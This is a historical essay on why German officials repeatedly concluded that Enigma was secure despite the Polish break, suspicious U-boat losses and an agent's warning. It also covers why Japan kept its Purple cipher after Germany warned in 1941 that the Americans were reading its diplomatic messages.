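Germany's own rules restricting access to secrets helped to protect the Allied secret in one case. In August 1943 the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, forwarded a report from an agent in the US Navy Department in Washington that the Allies were reading operational orders to U-boats. The German navy did not resolve whether this was true. According to Meyer, OKW/Chi, the cipher department of the armed forces high command, never heard about the report, because a Hitler directive of 1940 restricted secrets to those who needed them. Two of the department's senior cryptanalysts, Hüttenhain and Fricke, were therefore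 wrong but probably not lying when they told their interrogators in 1945 that agents had provided no information.

### The prisoner and the escaped officer

Hüttenhain and Fricke made that statement on 25 August 1945 to TICOM (1945), the Anglo-American teams that seized German codebreaking records and questioned the staff. The interrogators asked what knowledge they had of British and American codebreaking agencies, and they first answered "None whatever". When asked whether prisoners of war had revealed anything, they remembered a prisoner in North Africa who had said that the British and Americans operated with a very large joint "park" of Hollerith machinery. These machines sorted and counted punched cards, and businesses and government offices used them for accounts and statistics. Nobody on the German side had followed this up.

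Meyer thinks that "park" was a garbled reference to Bletchley Park. That is possible, but German also uses the word for a pool of machines or vehicles, as in *Maschinenpark*, so the prisoner may not have named the place. "Joint" is also a poor description of Bletchley at the time. The prisoner had probably been captured by May 1943, when the fighting in North Africa ended. The first contingent of Americans did not arrive at Bletchley until 30 August 1943, according to an American report on Hut 6 that Codes and Ciphers reproduces, although one American officer had already spent six months there. The prisoner may have heard that the Allies were cooperating and turned that into an account of a single establishment.

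The second report came from a German officer who escaped in North Africa late in 1943. Wilhelm Fenner, the senior cryptanalyst at OKW/Chi, told TICOM (1946) that this officer had described a large American deciphering organisation with Hollerith machines in North Africa. Meyer repeats the story without saying where the machines were, and adds that the Germans could not confirm it. The officer may have heard about one of the American signals intelligence units in the region, whose history is told in *American Signal Intelligence in Northwest Africa and Western Europe* (Howe, 2010). The main machines for breaking Enigma were in England and the United States, so a German search based on his report would have begun on the wrong continent.

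Neither man seems to have mentioned Enigma. The reports described codebreakers with plenty of machines, and German codebreakers used punch-card machines too. Fenner's department sent material to a central punch-card office in Berlin, and the German army's codebreakers had their own machines. A large collection of Hollerith punch-card machines therefore suggested a well-equipped agency, which might have been working on ciphers much weaker than Enigma.

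German specialists, however, had a particular reason to take an interest. At the beginning of 1940, army mathematicians studied the doubled message key that Rejewski had exploited and concluded that an enemy could sometimes use it to recover the day's key. Otto Buggisch, an army cryptanalyst, told TICOM (1945) that the attack would have required either a special machine or a long Hollerith operation. In an earlier interrogation by TICOM (1945), he said that a large complex of Hollerith machines could have carried it out, but that he had never heard that the Poles had one.

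The German army had identified the kind of equipment an enemy would need, and a prisoner later said that the Allies had a great deal of it. But the army had abandoned the double encipherment in 1940, so its experts could believe they had already removed the danger. The prisoner's report would have worried them only if they had suspected that machines could attack Enigma in another way, as the bombe did.

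### Was there nothing to see, or was nobody looking?

Nothing visible from outside distinguished the buildings as codebreaking sites, which is enough to explain why they went unnoticed. Weekly German aerial photographs of Bletchley or Letchworth would have shown that people worked there, but even a suspicious analyst could not have told from them whether Enigma was secure.

The two North African reports are different, because both men said outright that the machines belonged to codebreakers. An interrogator could have asked the prisoner where he had heard about the machines and who operated them. His answers might have been useless, since compartmentation had probably kept the important details from him too. But nobody asked, and the lack of a visible sign does not explain why.

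Fenner's answers suggest why a large number of machines did not alarm him. He said he had visited the Hollerith department only once and understood nothing of its processes. His department had failed to break a Swedish cipher machine, and he said that twice as many men and Holleriths would have made no difference. He thought only mistakes by the other side could have made a break possible. Someone who believed this could hear that the enemy had thousands of staff and rooms full of machines and still think his own ciphers were safe.

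His department was also small, with about 30 staff in 1938, 250 in 1942 and 120 by the end of the war, according to *The Auxiliary Devices of OKW/Chi*. The comparison with Bletchley is not quite fair, because the German army, navy, air force and Foreign Office all had their own codebreakers. But this division may have made a project on Bletchley's scale harder to imagine. Ratcliff argues that such beliefs about what was possible shaped the outcome more than technology did, and Fenner's remarks fit her argument well.

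Meyer suspects that more leaked out than the interrogations revealed. From 1943 the Germans repeatedly tightened Enigma's security, but they never lost confidence in Tunny. He suggests that they may have picked up gossip from people who knew about the Enigma work but not about Tunny. This is a guess, since no such leak has been identified. A simpler explanation, also in his article, is that the Germans had found evidence that the Poles read Enigma before the war, and this evidence gave them no reason to doubt Tunny.

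At least one senior German officer knew roughly what kind of effort he was facing. Late in the war General Gimmler, who coordinated cipher security for the armed forces, said in his lectures that the Americans had learned codebreaking from the British and now used the "most modern mechanical devices". Hüttenhain and Fricke dismissed him as having no technical knowledge. The conferences he instigated in the last winter of the war still concluded that the army and navy Enigmas were secure enough for practical use if operators followed the rules.

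## Why did Germany not conclude that Enigma was being read?

German codebreakers learned in the autumn of 1939 that the Poles had read Enigma before the war. German officers investigated the machine's security again in 1941, 1943 and 1944, and a naval lieutenant eventually worked out how an enemy could break it. Germany still used Enigma until the surrender. Each time, the investigators concluded that the machine was still secure and blamed something else, such as a fault they had already repaired, a captured list of keys, a traitor or Allied radar.

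Much of this story comes from Meyer, who assembled it for the NSA from captured files and the TICOM interrogations. The German witnesses contradict one another on several points, and all were explaining why their side had lost.

### The Wicher affair

Soon after conquering Poland, the German army found decrypts of German messages among captured Polish papers. Lieutenant Colonel Mettig, who later ran the army's codebreaking unit, mentioned three messages from a German cruiser in Spanish waters in 1937. In occupied Czechoslovakia, the Germans also caught a group of Polish codebreaking staff, who told them that Poland had broken Enigma. Another clue was in captured pay records, which showed that the Polish cipher bureau had paid two mathematics students from Posen (now Poznań) exceptionally well.

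None of the captured Polish staff knew the method, because the Poles had strictly divided the work. The young mathematicians who did know it had escaped abroad.

The army gave the technical question to three newcomers. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) identifies them as Carl Boehm and Friedrich Steinberg, who came from insurance companies, and Hans Pietsch, who had worked for a journal of mathematical reviews. They apparently had no experience with ciphers, but they soon found that the doubled message key was a weakness, the same one Rejewski had exploited in 1932. The army stopped doubling the key on 1 May 1940, which removed the pattern on which the Polish methods depended.

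Once the fault was repaired, the investigators saw no current threat from the Polish success. They already doubted that the Poles had owned suitable machinery, and they don't seem to have considered that people clever enough to find one way into Enigma might find another.

Wilhelm Fenner of OKW/Chi never saw the Polish documents. Captain Kempe of the army kept them and, because the two men were on bad terms, told Fenner only that they proved a break. Even after the war Fenner would not state as fact that the Poles had succeeded. He thought they might occasionally have read a few messages that careless operators had sent with the same setting. He was also judging his own work, since between 1926 and 1932 he had helped the manufacturer's engineer, Willi Korn, develop the plugboard.

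In 1940 the Germans searched French offices for signs that France had read Enigma. Files in the French Admiralty showed that British experts had come to help break naval Enigma, but that neither country had succeeded. In Paris they found documents about a man in the German high command who had sold France information about the keys of another cipher in the early 1930s.

In 1943 General Fellgiebel, the head of army signals, ordered a new round of interrogations. Two Polish officers in a prison camp at Hamburg then confirmed that Poland had read the German army's Enigma for several years before the war. Pietsch went to question them. Otto Buggisch, the army cryptanalyst, recalled that they talked willingly because secrecy seemed pointless after so long. Mettig claimed that they refused to talk, and blamed the Abwehr for letting them agree on a story beforehand. In Buggisch's fuller account,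 the officers remembered that a sudden German change had stopped the reading but could not say when, so Pietsch could not tell which of several changes was responsible. He brought back a vague story, and the army again decided that the danger was past.

### The navy's review of October 1941

The navy had its own codebreakers and its own version of Enigma. Meyer writes that the naval command apparently did not know about Wicher, though he also says that naval representatives attended some of the interrogations in 1943. The navy's doubts came from events at sea. Timothy Mulligan reconstructed the navy's first major inquiry in a 1985 article, and the Naval Submarine League, an American association, has published a digest of it.

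In early September 1941 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed that convoys were beginning to avoid his patrol lines and asked the Naval War Staff whether the enemy might have the code. The staff replied on 19 September that a penetration of the cipher "does not come into question", but opened an investigation. On 28 September Dönitz learned that a British submarine had surprised U-67 and U-111 at a refuelling rendezvous off the Cape Verde Islands. He told the staff that the explanation was either compromised ciphers or treason.

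The staff's report of 24 October examined four cases. In one, the Germans had deciphered a British message of 6 September that described with surprising accuracy the U-boats heading for the South Atlantic. The staff pointed out that the boats had used their radios west of Spain and that one had sunk a Dutch tanker. The British could therefore have learned of them from sightings and from direction-finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings from several stations.

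The staff thought the Cape Verde ambush too feeble to be a trap, because the British had sent only one submarine to the bay where three U-boats were to meet. The staff did note that U-111 had named the bay in a radio message. A British order of 17 September had also routed merchant ships near St Paul Rocks, in the middle of the Atlantic, as if its writer knew where the U-boats were patrolling. The staff attributed this routing to air reconnaissance, sightings, direction-finding and "businesslike staff work".

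That left the possibility of capture. The British had taken the supply ship *Gedania* and the submarine U-570, and might now have an Enigma machine. The navy's cryptographers thought both crews had had time to destroy the most important papers, and U-570's key tables expired at the end of October anyway. They argued that without a complete set of papers, the British would have to rely on laborious trial and error, with little chance of success. The four cases did not include U-110 or the weather ships, from which the British had taken naval keys that summer.

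Each of these explanations was plausible, and the British did use direction-finding and air patrols. The staff showed that each incident could have happened without codebreaking, but it does not seem to have weighed this against the possibility that one broken cipher explained the convoys, the ambush and the shipping order together. In the month of the report, the British were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after the Germans sent them, and all 15 Allied convoys avoided the patrol lines.

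Because the staff could not rule out betrayal, the navy limited its new U-boat cipher to eight naval commands and six flotillas. That reduced the number of possible traitors but would not have hindered a codebreaker working from intercepted messages.

### Every rendezvous in August 1943

Dönitz asked again in February 1943 whether the Allies were reading Enigma. The War Staff again judged the ciphers secure and concentrated on Allied radar. In March his submarines did so well against the convoys that he felt sure his communications were secure. In May they suffered such heavy losses that he withdrew most of them from the North Atlantic, but he still concentrated on radar. The navy dismissed rumours about broken codes as Allied propaganda meant to damage the crews' morale.

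The Allies also investigated their own naval cipher after the convoy losses of March, correctly decided that the Germans were reading it, and changed it in June. They had a big advantage in this, because they were reading U-boat messages and could look in them for signs of what the Germans knew.

In early August 1943, Allied forces appeared at every U-boat rendezvous for about a week, and the German navy's analysts noticed the marked change. Radar did not explain this well, because it detects a submarine only within its range, and somebody first has to send the aircraft or ship to the right patch of ocean. The navy considered whether its cipher had been broken, but treated the idea as "tentative".

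The Abwehr's station in Switzerland then forwarded a warning dated 10 August, which *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014) reproduces from the naval files. The informant reported that the Americans had been deciphering orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all of them. The Abwehr described the informant as a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department and, according to Meyer, considered this source its best in Washington. The secretary may have been a German agent, or may have confided in Swiss officials who told the Germans.

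*Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), Roderick Bailey's review of Ratcliff's book in Times Higher Education, quotes her verdict that German counterintelligence had "discovered the biggest secret of the war". The warning was accurate, but it was only a couple of sentences long, and it neither explained how the Americans read the orders nor quoted one. A careful officer could have suspected an Allied trick to make Germany abandon a good cipher. Still, the warning arrived within days of the rendezvous incidents, and each made the other more credible.

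The navy's cipher security staff replied that continuous reading was out of the question. They accepted that the Allies might have recovered keys from a sunken U-boat, so they ordered crews to alter the printed keys with a secret keyword, Andromeda. According to a British study, such a keyword gave little protection. Someone who had the printed key needed to try only 208 combinations (8 rotor orders times 26 plugboard arrangements), compared with 336 rotor orders and about 140 million million plugboard arrangements for someone without it. A codebreaker who recovered each key with a crib didn't need the printed list, so altering the key made it no harder to find.

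The navy could have used the change as an experiment. If the Allies had kept finding U-boats afterwards, the navy would have known that old printed keys were not the whole explanation. Meyer records no such test, but he reports that the navy eventually conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943. It maintained that they could have done this only by obtaining the keyword as well as all the cipher papers.

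### March 1944 and Lieutenant Frowein

In March 1944 the Allies sank the submarine UIT-22 and the supply tanker *Brake* around a rendezvous in the Indian Ocean. They had not first arranged for an aircraft to sight the vessels, which would have explained how they were found. Some Allied officers feared that the sinkings had revealed that Enigma was being read. According to the Naval Submarine League's digest, Dönitz again accepted direction-finding as the explanation. Meyer describes a more serious cipher crisis, which led to special settings for each U-boat. Both accounts may be right, since *Naval Enigma compromise* dates the individual keys to late 1944, months after the sinkings.

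In July 1944 the navy finally had someone attack its own machine. Hans-Joachim Frowein, a lieutenant in the naval codebreaking service, began with two officers and ten men. He told his interrogators that he had "started with no knowledge of the Enigma machine", and the navy later left him only two men of any ability. By January 1945 he had shown that an enemy could break the four-rotor naval Enigma with a crib of 25 letters. That figure comes from Weierud and Zabell, who rely on Frowein's own interrogation, and is probably better than Meyer's figure of 50. The crib in Turing's manual, KEINE ZUSAETZE ZUM VORBERIQT, also has 25 letters.

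The navy decorated Frowein and ordered changes to the rotors, but the war was nearly over. His study proved only that Enigma could be broken, so the navy could still believe that the Allies had not broken it. But the study also showed that the navy could have discovered the weakness earlier with few resources, since a beginner with a small staff had done it in about six months. In 1941 the War Staff had asked what the British could do with captured papers. It could instead have asked a few clever people to try breaking the machine without them.

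The army was more suspicious. In 1944 its analysts found a general way to solve "compromise cases" with what they called an "extensive cryptanalytic auxilliary device". They thought four messages sent with the same setting could be enough if the enemy had suitable machinery, whereas earlier German studies had put the number at about 30. The army analysts also examined the navy's Enigma procedures and judged them "totally inadequate". *The War Diary of Inspectorate 7/VI* (2017) reports that part of the army's evidence survived because someone buried its signals intelligence service's files at a camp in Glasenbach, Austria, where searchers found them in 1947.

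The army also studied treachery. Its analysts calculated that a cipher clerk could give away the day's key by choosing just five message keys in a way agreed with the enemy, and that even careful checks would not expose him. They strongly suspected that some clerk was doing this. But loyal operators had accidentally given Rejewski similar help by choosing keys such as jjj.

### How much ten suspicious incidents prove

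An invented example shows why the pattern at sea could look damning to one officer and inconclusive to another. Suppose an officer starts out thinking that there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has broken the cipher. That is odds of 1 to 19. Ten suspicious incidents then occur, and he judges each of them to be 1.5 times likelier if the cipher is broken than if it is secure. To update his odds, he multiplies them by 1.5 for each incident:

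(1/19) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7/19 ≈ 3

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of about 75 per cent. Now suppose he believes the enemy has excellent radar, which would produce nearly the same incidents. Each incident is then only 1.1 times as likely if the cipher is broken as if it is secure. Since 1.1¹⁰ is about 2.6, his final odds are 2.6 to 19, a probability of about 12 per cent.

| Starting probability (invented) | How much likelier each incident is if the cipher is broken | Probability after ten incidents |
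|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 times | 75% |
| 5% | 1.1 times | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.5 times | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 times | 0.3% |

The officer's starting probability matters as much as radar does. If the cipher experts have assured him that an attack would need impractical machinery, he might start by putting the chance that Enigma is being read at one in a thousand. Ten incidents that would have convinced a more open-minded colleague would then raise his estimate only to 5 per cent.

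He can also go wrong by judging the incidents one at a time, as the War Staff did in October 1941. A single incident with a ratio of 1.5 raises 5 per cent to just over 7 per cent, which hardly seems worth acting on. If he goes back to 5 per cent before considering each new incident, he will never get much above 7 per cent, however many occur.

The multiplication assumes that the incidents are independent of one another whether or not the cipher is broken, and that assumption strengthens the suspicious officer's case. If a new radar set would explain all ten, he learns little from the tenth that he had not learned from the first. He needs evidence that radar would not produce, such as the agent's report. If he thought such a report five times as likely with a broken cipher, his 12 per cent would rise to about 41 per cent. If he suspected a trick and thought it only 1.5 times as likely, his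 estimate would rise only to 17 per cent.

He also doesn't have to be convinced that the cipher is broken before he acts. At a 12 per cent chance, replacing it is worthwhile if the loss from a broken cipher would be more than about eight times the cost of the replacement. Germany had built more than 30,000 Enigmas, so switching to a new machine in the middle of a war would have been very expensive. Smaller precautions were worth taking at a much lower level of suspicion, and the German services took many of them.

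### Who judged the machine, and what they knew

Germany had capable mathematicians. Weierud and Zabell name three wartime cryptanalysts who later became presidents of the German Mathematical Society. But the services recruited most of their mathematicians only after the war began, and until the autumn of 1939 the army had no unit that worked solely on the security of its own communications. Engineers showed cipher machines to cryptanalysts only after designing them, and sometimes did not show them at all.

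Erich Hüttenhain brought the first mathematicians into OKW/Chi. According to his successor in the post-war German cipher service, he chose some of them partly to keep them away from the front. Gisbert Hasenjaeger, who helped review the army Enigma there, was a wounded soldier who had not yet attended university. He later became a well-known logician and admitted that he had missed one of the machine's main weaknesses. The navy seems to have employed few high-level mathematicians, if any.

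Waldemar Werther, who directed codebreaking for the German air force on parts of the Eastern Front, complained that trained mathematicians often only calculated how many possibilities a system allowed, while other people broke it. This was unfair to mathematicians, who had broken Enigma, but he had identified a real mistake. Enigma's enormous number of settings had not protected it from the Poles or the British.

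The German analysts also had to test Enigma without seeing how operators used it, because the services would not give them real messages. Their Wicher investigation therefore assumed a hypothetical operator, while the Poles had years of experience with actual ones. Walter Fricke, an army cryptanalyst who moved to OKW/Chi in 1944, saw a similar gap between design and use in the Russian ciphers his colleagues attacked. He thought the ciphers were secure if used properly, and that their designers in Moscow would have been very unhappy to see what operators did with them.

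Even when German cryptanalysts found weaknesses, their warnings had little effect. Fricke recalled that in 1942 all the army's hand ciphers were solvable. When the cryptanalysts reported this, the army's communications staff replied that Germany had won all its battles so far with those ciphers and that there was no need to burden the troops with new ones.

*German Cryptologic Effort*, an NSA history, lists three German cipher bureaus with clearly separate duties in the years after the First World War. By 1939 there were six, and a plan to coordinate them came too late in the war to take effect. An officer named Barthel told TICOM that Austrian codebreakers had occasionally found the daily Enigma key before Germany annexed Austria in 1938, but the army apparently never told another agency. Kempe kept the Polish papers from Fenner, and OKW/Chi never heard about the agent in Washington. Even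 the army's discovery about the doubled message key had little effect elsewhere. The air force kept using doubled keys in one cipher until the Norwegian campaign ended in June 1940, and the navy still used them in several cases in 1944.

In terms of the invented example, each agency multiplied its odds only by the clues it held. Someone who knew about the Austrians, the Poles, the rendezvous and the agent would have had a much stronger case than anyone did.

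In the German navy, the people who checked the ciphers worked for the organisation that depended on those ciphers. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a report by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, places the German intercept service inside the Naval Communications division. A small staff in that service gave the navy's verdicts on Enigma. Fenner was in a similar position, since he and his colleagues had rejected a reflector with changeable wiring in 1929. In 1945 Buggisch listed the fixed reflector among Enigma's five main weaknesses.

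### Blindness or a wrong diagnosis?

Ratcliff calls the German failure blindness and notes that the internal investigations all certified the ciphers as secure. According to the abstract of *Search for Security*, her chapter on the navy, the investigators used poor methods and dismissed "rather obvious signs" of a broken cipher. They blamed agents and, above all, the supposed superiority of Allied radar. German officers had similarly blamed loose talk and spies for the loss of the battleship *Bismarck* in 1941.

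Meyer argues that from 1943 the Germans behaved as if they knew that the Allies were reading Enigma. In late 1942, around the time of the Allied landings in North Africa, General Martini, the air force's chief signals officer, had already banned sending operational orders by radio. In 1943 air force intelligence staff in northern Italy received orders to send secret information by cipher teleprinter and to use Enigma only in exceptional cases. In Italy alone the Germans used 11 Enigma keys at once, so that the loss of one would expose only part of the traffic. Meyer thinks the senior officers who told TICOM that Enigma was unbreakable were less reliable sources than the war diary and their own subordinates.

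These precautions are weaker evidence than he suggests. Any army expects to lose some keys, and dividing messages among many keys makes sense whether or not anyone suspects a break. An air force sergeant gave better evidence when he said that intelligence reports used codewords for Allied units in case the enemy was deciphering Enigma. But Meyer also reports that an improved rotor was ready for production in February 1943, and that officials put off a decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They would hardly have waited if they had known that the enemy was reading their messages.

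Meyer concludes that the Germans never discovered the truth, so he and Ratcliff disagree less than they appear to. In his account, the Germans worried about Enigma but looked for traitors and stolen keys, while the Allies were solving the keys from the messages. That describes the army and air force fairly well. Ratcliff's criticism fits the navy better, especially in August 1943, when its security staff rejected continuous reading as impossible within days of the rendezvous incidents. I would not call the signs of 1941 obvious, though, because radio bearings and sightings could account for each of them.

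The Germans' trust in Tunny supports Meyer's claim that they were reacting to particular evidence against Enigma. He argues that they judged a machine mainly by whether the enemy had captured it or read its messages before, and less by analysing it. His example is a Siemens teleprinter cipher machine that the British called Sturgeon. The German air force stopped sending secrets on it soon after the enemy captured one in North Africa.

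Weierud and Zabell give the analysts more credit. In the summer of 1942, the army cryptanalyst Heinrich Döring showed that the early Siemens machines were easy to break when operators reused settings. In 1943 he found that an improved version was also insecure. Swedish codebreakers had been reading Siemens traffic on lines that passed through Sweden.

German analysts had also caught a serious fault in an early version of Tunny. In 1937 Hüttenhain and a colleague, Fritz Menzer, found that they could solve a message from it within two days. The designers then made some of the wheels move irregularly, but the new movement had a weakness that later German studies missed. Karl Stein, the mathematician responsible for testing the machine, told a colleague after the war that he had not been very good at cryptology.

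Nothing like the Wicher scare had raised doubts about Tunny, and German officers treated the cipher teleprinter as the safe alternative to Enigma. General Gimmler recommended teleprinters and couriers in his lectures for the most secret material. Where the teleprinter link used Tunny, officers who followed this advice moved their secrets from Enigma to another cipher that the British could read.

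## Why did Japan keep using broken ciphers after it was warned?

In May 1941 Germany correctly warned Japan that the United States was reading the messages of the Japanese ambassador in Washington. The Americans soon read the warning themselves, because the Japanese ambassador in Berlin had passed it to Tokyo in the Purple cipher. The Japanese Foreign Ministry tightened its rules for handling codes but kept the Purple machine, and the Americans could read the Berlin embassy's reports until 1945.

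### The messages of May 1941

The Department of Defense's *The "Magic" Background of Pearl Harbor* prints the American translations of the exchange. Baron Oshima, the ambassador in Berlin, had already worried about the security of his messages earlier in the year, when news of the foreign minister's planned trip to Europe leaked out, and Tokyo had told him they were safe. He also suspected the Germans and Italians of reading Japanese codes, and asked Japanese officials to reword messages before showing them to either ally. This was sensible, because an ally who knew the exact wording of a message could use it to help break the code.

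On 3 May Oshima reported a visit from a German whose name the translators wrote as "Staamaa". Someone corrected this to Stahmer, the name of a German diplomat, on the worksheet that the NSA (2013) declassified. The visitor said German intelligence had established fairly reliably that the American government was reading Ambassador Nomura's messages, and he asked Japan to take drastic steps. Oshima thought at least two circumstances supported the visitor's claim. One was that Germany itself was reading Japanese messages. The second is unknown because the Americans did not have the last two-thirds of the telegram.

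| Sent in 1941 | From and to | Content | American translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Oshima to Tokyo | Germany believes that Washington is reading Nomura's messages | 6 May |
| 5 May | Tokyo to Nomura | It appears "almost certain" that the Americans are reading your messages; do you suspect this? | 5 May |
| 5 May | Nomura to Tokyo | My staff take the strictest precautions; please send details | 6 May |
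| 5 May | Tokyo to Oshima | Ask the Germans what their evidence is | 6 May |
| 7 May | Tokyo to Nomura | The Germans refuse to give their evidence | 7 May |
| 20 May | Nomura to Tokyo | The Americans are reading some of our codes, though I do not know which | 21 May |

A second worksheet from the NSA (2013) shows that Tokyo sent its question to Nomura in Purple. If the Germans were right, the Americans would learn from the question that Japan had become suspicious. By 20 May Nomura was more careful and refused to name his informant by telegram. He promised to send the details by courier or some other safe means, so the decrypts don't show how he knew.

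The Americans were careful too. They made only two copies of Tokyo's message of 7 May, according to a note on its worksheet (NSA, 2013), for Admiral Noyes and General Mauborgne, who ran communications for the navy and the army. *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 1994) lists nine senior officials and the president's naval aide as the usual recipients of diplomatic decrypts.

### New rules for the clerks

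On 7 May Tokyo ordered its embassies in Washington, Rome and Bangkok to start using new regulations for both of its cipher machines, Purple and the older A machine. The next day it told the Washington embassy that only Counsellor Iguchi should handle a special code for important messages. He was not to ask the telegraph clerks for help, however long or urgent the message. Tokyo also wanted the embassy to burn the recent telegrams.

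The embassy objected at once. Nomura had just begun talks with Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, and the number of telegrams was rising. Minister Wakasugi, Nomura's deputy, replied on 9 May that one recent message had taken six men six hours. At that rate, one man would have needed 36 hours. Wakasugi asked for three clerks back and a fourth from Chicago, and four days later he warned that some of the staff would fall ill.

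Tokyo's precautions could have stopped a disloyal clerk or a thief, but the Americans had solved Purple without the help of either. They translated the order about the new regulations on the day Tokyo sent it. On 21 June the Foreign Ministry did introduce a new hand code, which the Americans called J-19. But the ministry had replaced similar codes several times since 1940, so this change may have had nothing to do with the warning.

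Other messages suggest that Japanese officials mainly feared theft. On 1 December 1941, Tokyo told its embassy in London to dispose of its cipher machine and take particular care to break up the important parts. In October 1942, Japan's military attaché in Berlin warned his superiors that a specialist could open any safe and photograph a codebook in an instant. His telegram, which the NSA (2014) declassified, cited a real case in which Germany and Italy had photographed the American attachés' code and used it to read reports from Egypt about the British army. He also felt sure that Germany was reading Japanese messages. The Americans translated his warning in February 1943.

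### What Oshima gave away

Oshima was a lieutenant general as well as an ambassador, and he had supported the Nazi Party since its early days. Hitler and his commanders talked to him freely, and he sent Tokyo regular, detailed reports in Purple. NSA's *Baron Oshima's Contributions* (1998), which draws on a book by the historian Carl Boyd, describes some of them. Late in 1943, the Germans took him on a tour of their defences along the French coast. An American listening post in Eritrea intercepted his long report to Tokyo, and General Eisenhower's staff used it to plan the Normandy landings. At the end of the war, he described the collapse of the German state.

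The article also claims that Oshima gave the United States its only authentic information about the fighting between Germany and the Soviet Union. This is unlikely to be true of the Allies as a whole, because the British were reading German messages about the same front.

Reading Purple also took up American codebreakers' time in 1941. Parker writes that the diplomatic messages almost overwhelmed the US Navy's few codebreakers in Washington and left them little time for JN-25, the naval code that carried the fleet's plans. Two-thirds of the navy's officer cryptanalysts were in Washington when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. If Japan had abandoned Purple in May, some of them might have moved to JN-25. Nobody knows whether they would have read it in time, but Japan may have lost less by keeping Purple in 1941 than in 1943, when Oshima was touring the French coast.

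### The *Chicago Tribune* and Thomas Dewey

American newspapers came close to exposing the naval codebreaking in June 1942. On 7 June, as the Battle of Midway was ending, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known about the Japanese plan in advance. Its correspondent, Stanley Johnston, had been aboard a navy ship in the Pacific, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Newspapers in Washington, New York and San Francisco carried the same details.

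The newspaper article only hinted at codebreaking, but it described the make-up of the Japanese fleet. US investigators recognised the details from a secret naval dispatch. A Japanese officer who knew the fleet's orders could have compared them with the article and wondered how the Americans had got so much right.

The government tried to prosecute the newspaper under the Espionage Act. Johnston and J. Loy Maloney, the *Tribune*'s managing editor, testified before a grand jury in Chicago, and the transcript for 18 August survives as *In re Investigation of Chicago Tribune*. The jurors refused to indict anyone. The National Security Archive (2017), a research group at George Washington University, reports that senior officials had doubts about the case.

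War History Online's *A journalist from the Chicago Tribune published classified naval information during WWII* attributes the jurors' decision to a lack of testimony from the navy and a gap in the Act, which did not cover enemy secrets. The article is careless, since it says the two men were acquitted although nobody had charged them. But its first explanation is plausible, because to prove that the story had done harm, the navy would have had to tell the jurors what Johnston had given away. Rosenberg-Douglas (2017) writes that for 74 years only the jurors could explain their decision, until historians won a court battle to unseal the records.

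No known Japanese document shows that Tokyo noticed the story. The Japanese navy changed JN-25 that August, but it changed the code regularly anyway. Japan no longer had an embassy in the United States, although a diplomat from a neutral country could easily have bought the newspaper.

General Marshall tried twice to keep the codebreaking out of the 1944 election campaign. Colonel Carter Clarke first brought Dewey a letter from Marshall, but Dewey stopped reading when he saw that he would have to keep the contents secret, and gave it back. Clarke then returned with a revised letter, dated 27 September. Dewey read it and kept silent during the campaign.

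Marshall told Dewey that Oshima's messages were "our main basis of information regarding Hitler's intentions in Europe" (also quoted in Wikipedia's *Japanese army and diplomatic codes*). He was urging Dewey to keep the codebreaking secret, so he had reason to stress the messages' value. By then the British were also reading German high command messages encrypted with the Tunny cipher.

The same letter describes a case in which Japan did react. American agents had secretly searched Japanese offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. According to Marshall, Japan then changed its military attaché code worldwide, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one. If he was right about the cause, Japan replaced this code because it saw signs of a burglary, though the German warning of 1941 had not led it to make such a change.

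Boyd writes that Oshima died in 1975 without learning that the Allies had read his messages. This is surprising because newspapers printed Marshall's letter, which named him, in December 1945. The Allies arrested Oshima as a war criminal that same month, so he may have missed it.

### Why the ministry trusted Purple

In August 1945, before the occupation forces arrived, Japanese officials in Tokyo burned many army, navy and Foreign Ministry papers. Much of what is known about the decisions of May 1941 therefore comes from the American decrypts, which contain Tokyo's orders but not the discussions that led to them.

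Historians have still found important Japanese records. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Broke U.S. Code Before Pearl Harbor, Researcher Finds* reports the historian Minohara's discovery that Japan was reading American diplomatic messages before the war. Ken Kotani, of the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, also used newly discovered records in a 2005 article. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises the article's finding as "Japan could read Allied diplomatic codes".

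Japanese officials therefore knew from experience that codebreakers could read a great power's diplomatic messages. But an American specialist told the newspaper that the American codes "were not tremendously sophisticated", so breaking them would not necessarily have made the Japanese doubt their own machine. The American compilers of the May 1941 messages wrote of the Japanese diplomats' "blind trust" in their codes, though they thought diplomats of every nation, including the United States, had the same weakness.

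Japan's trust in its cipher machine is a better explanation than the one many accounts add, that the Japanese expected the difficulty of their language to protect their messages. Nothing in the messages of May 1941 supports the language explanation. The Japanese had also learned from Herbert Yardley's 1931 book that Americans read their diplomatic codes in the 1920s, and they had responded by adopting better systems, including cipher machines. The Germans likewise believed that Enigma had too many settings for anyone to search.

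The warning gave Tokyo little reason to suspect Purple in particular, because it did not specify which code the Americans were reading or how. A spy in the embassy or a break into one of the weaker hand codes could also have made the German report true. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that Tokyo thought these other explanations were together 20 times as likely as the Americans having solved Purple. Even if it believed the report completely, Tokyo would have put the chance that they had solved Purple at only 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Nomura later discovered that the Americans were reading "some of our codes", but he did not know which, so this did not point to Purple either.

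The Germans could have raised that figure greatly by quoting a message that Nomura had sent only in Purple. Even then, Tokyo would have had to rule out a leak from Nomura's staff. The agent's warning that reached the German navy in August 1943 also lacked such a quotation.

Germany presumably withheld its evidence to protect its informant. The two allies also shared little about codebreaking. *German-Japanese Cooperation in Communication Intelligence*, an American study, found little evidence of effective exchange between them. Tokyo did not respond to early proposals in 1942 to trade German results on British codes for Japanese help with American naval ones. Tokyo may also have doubted Germany's motives in 1941, because Germany had reason to dislike the talks in Washington and a scare about codes would have disrupted them. No message in the exchange shows that anyone in Tokyo thought this.

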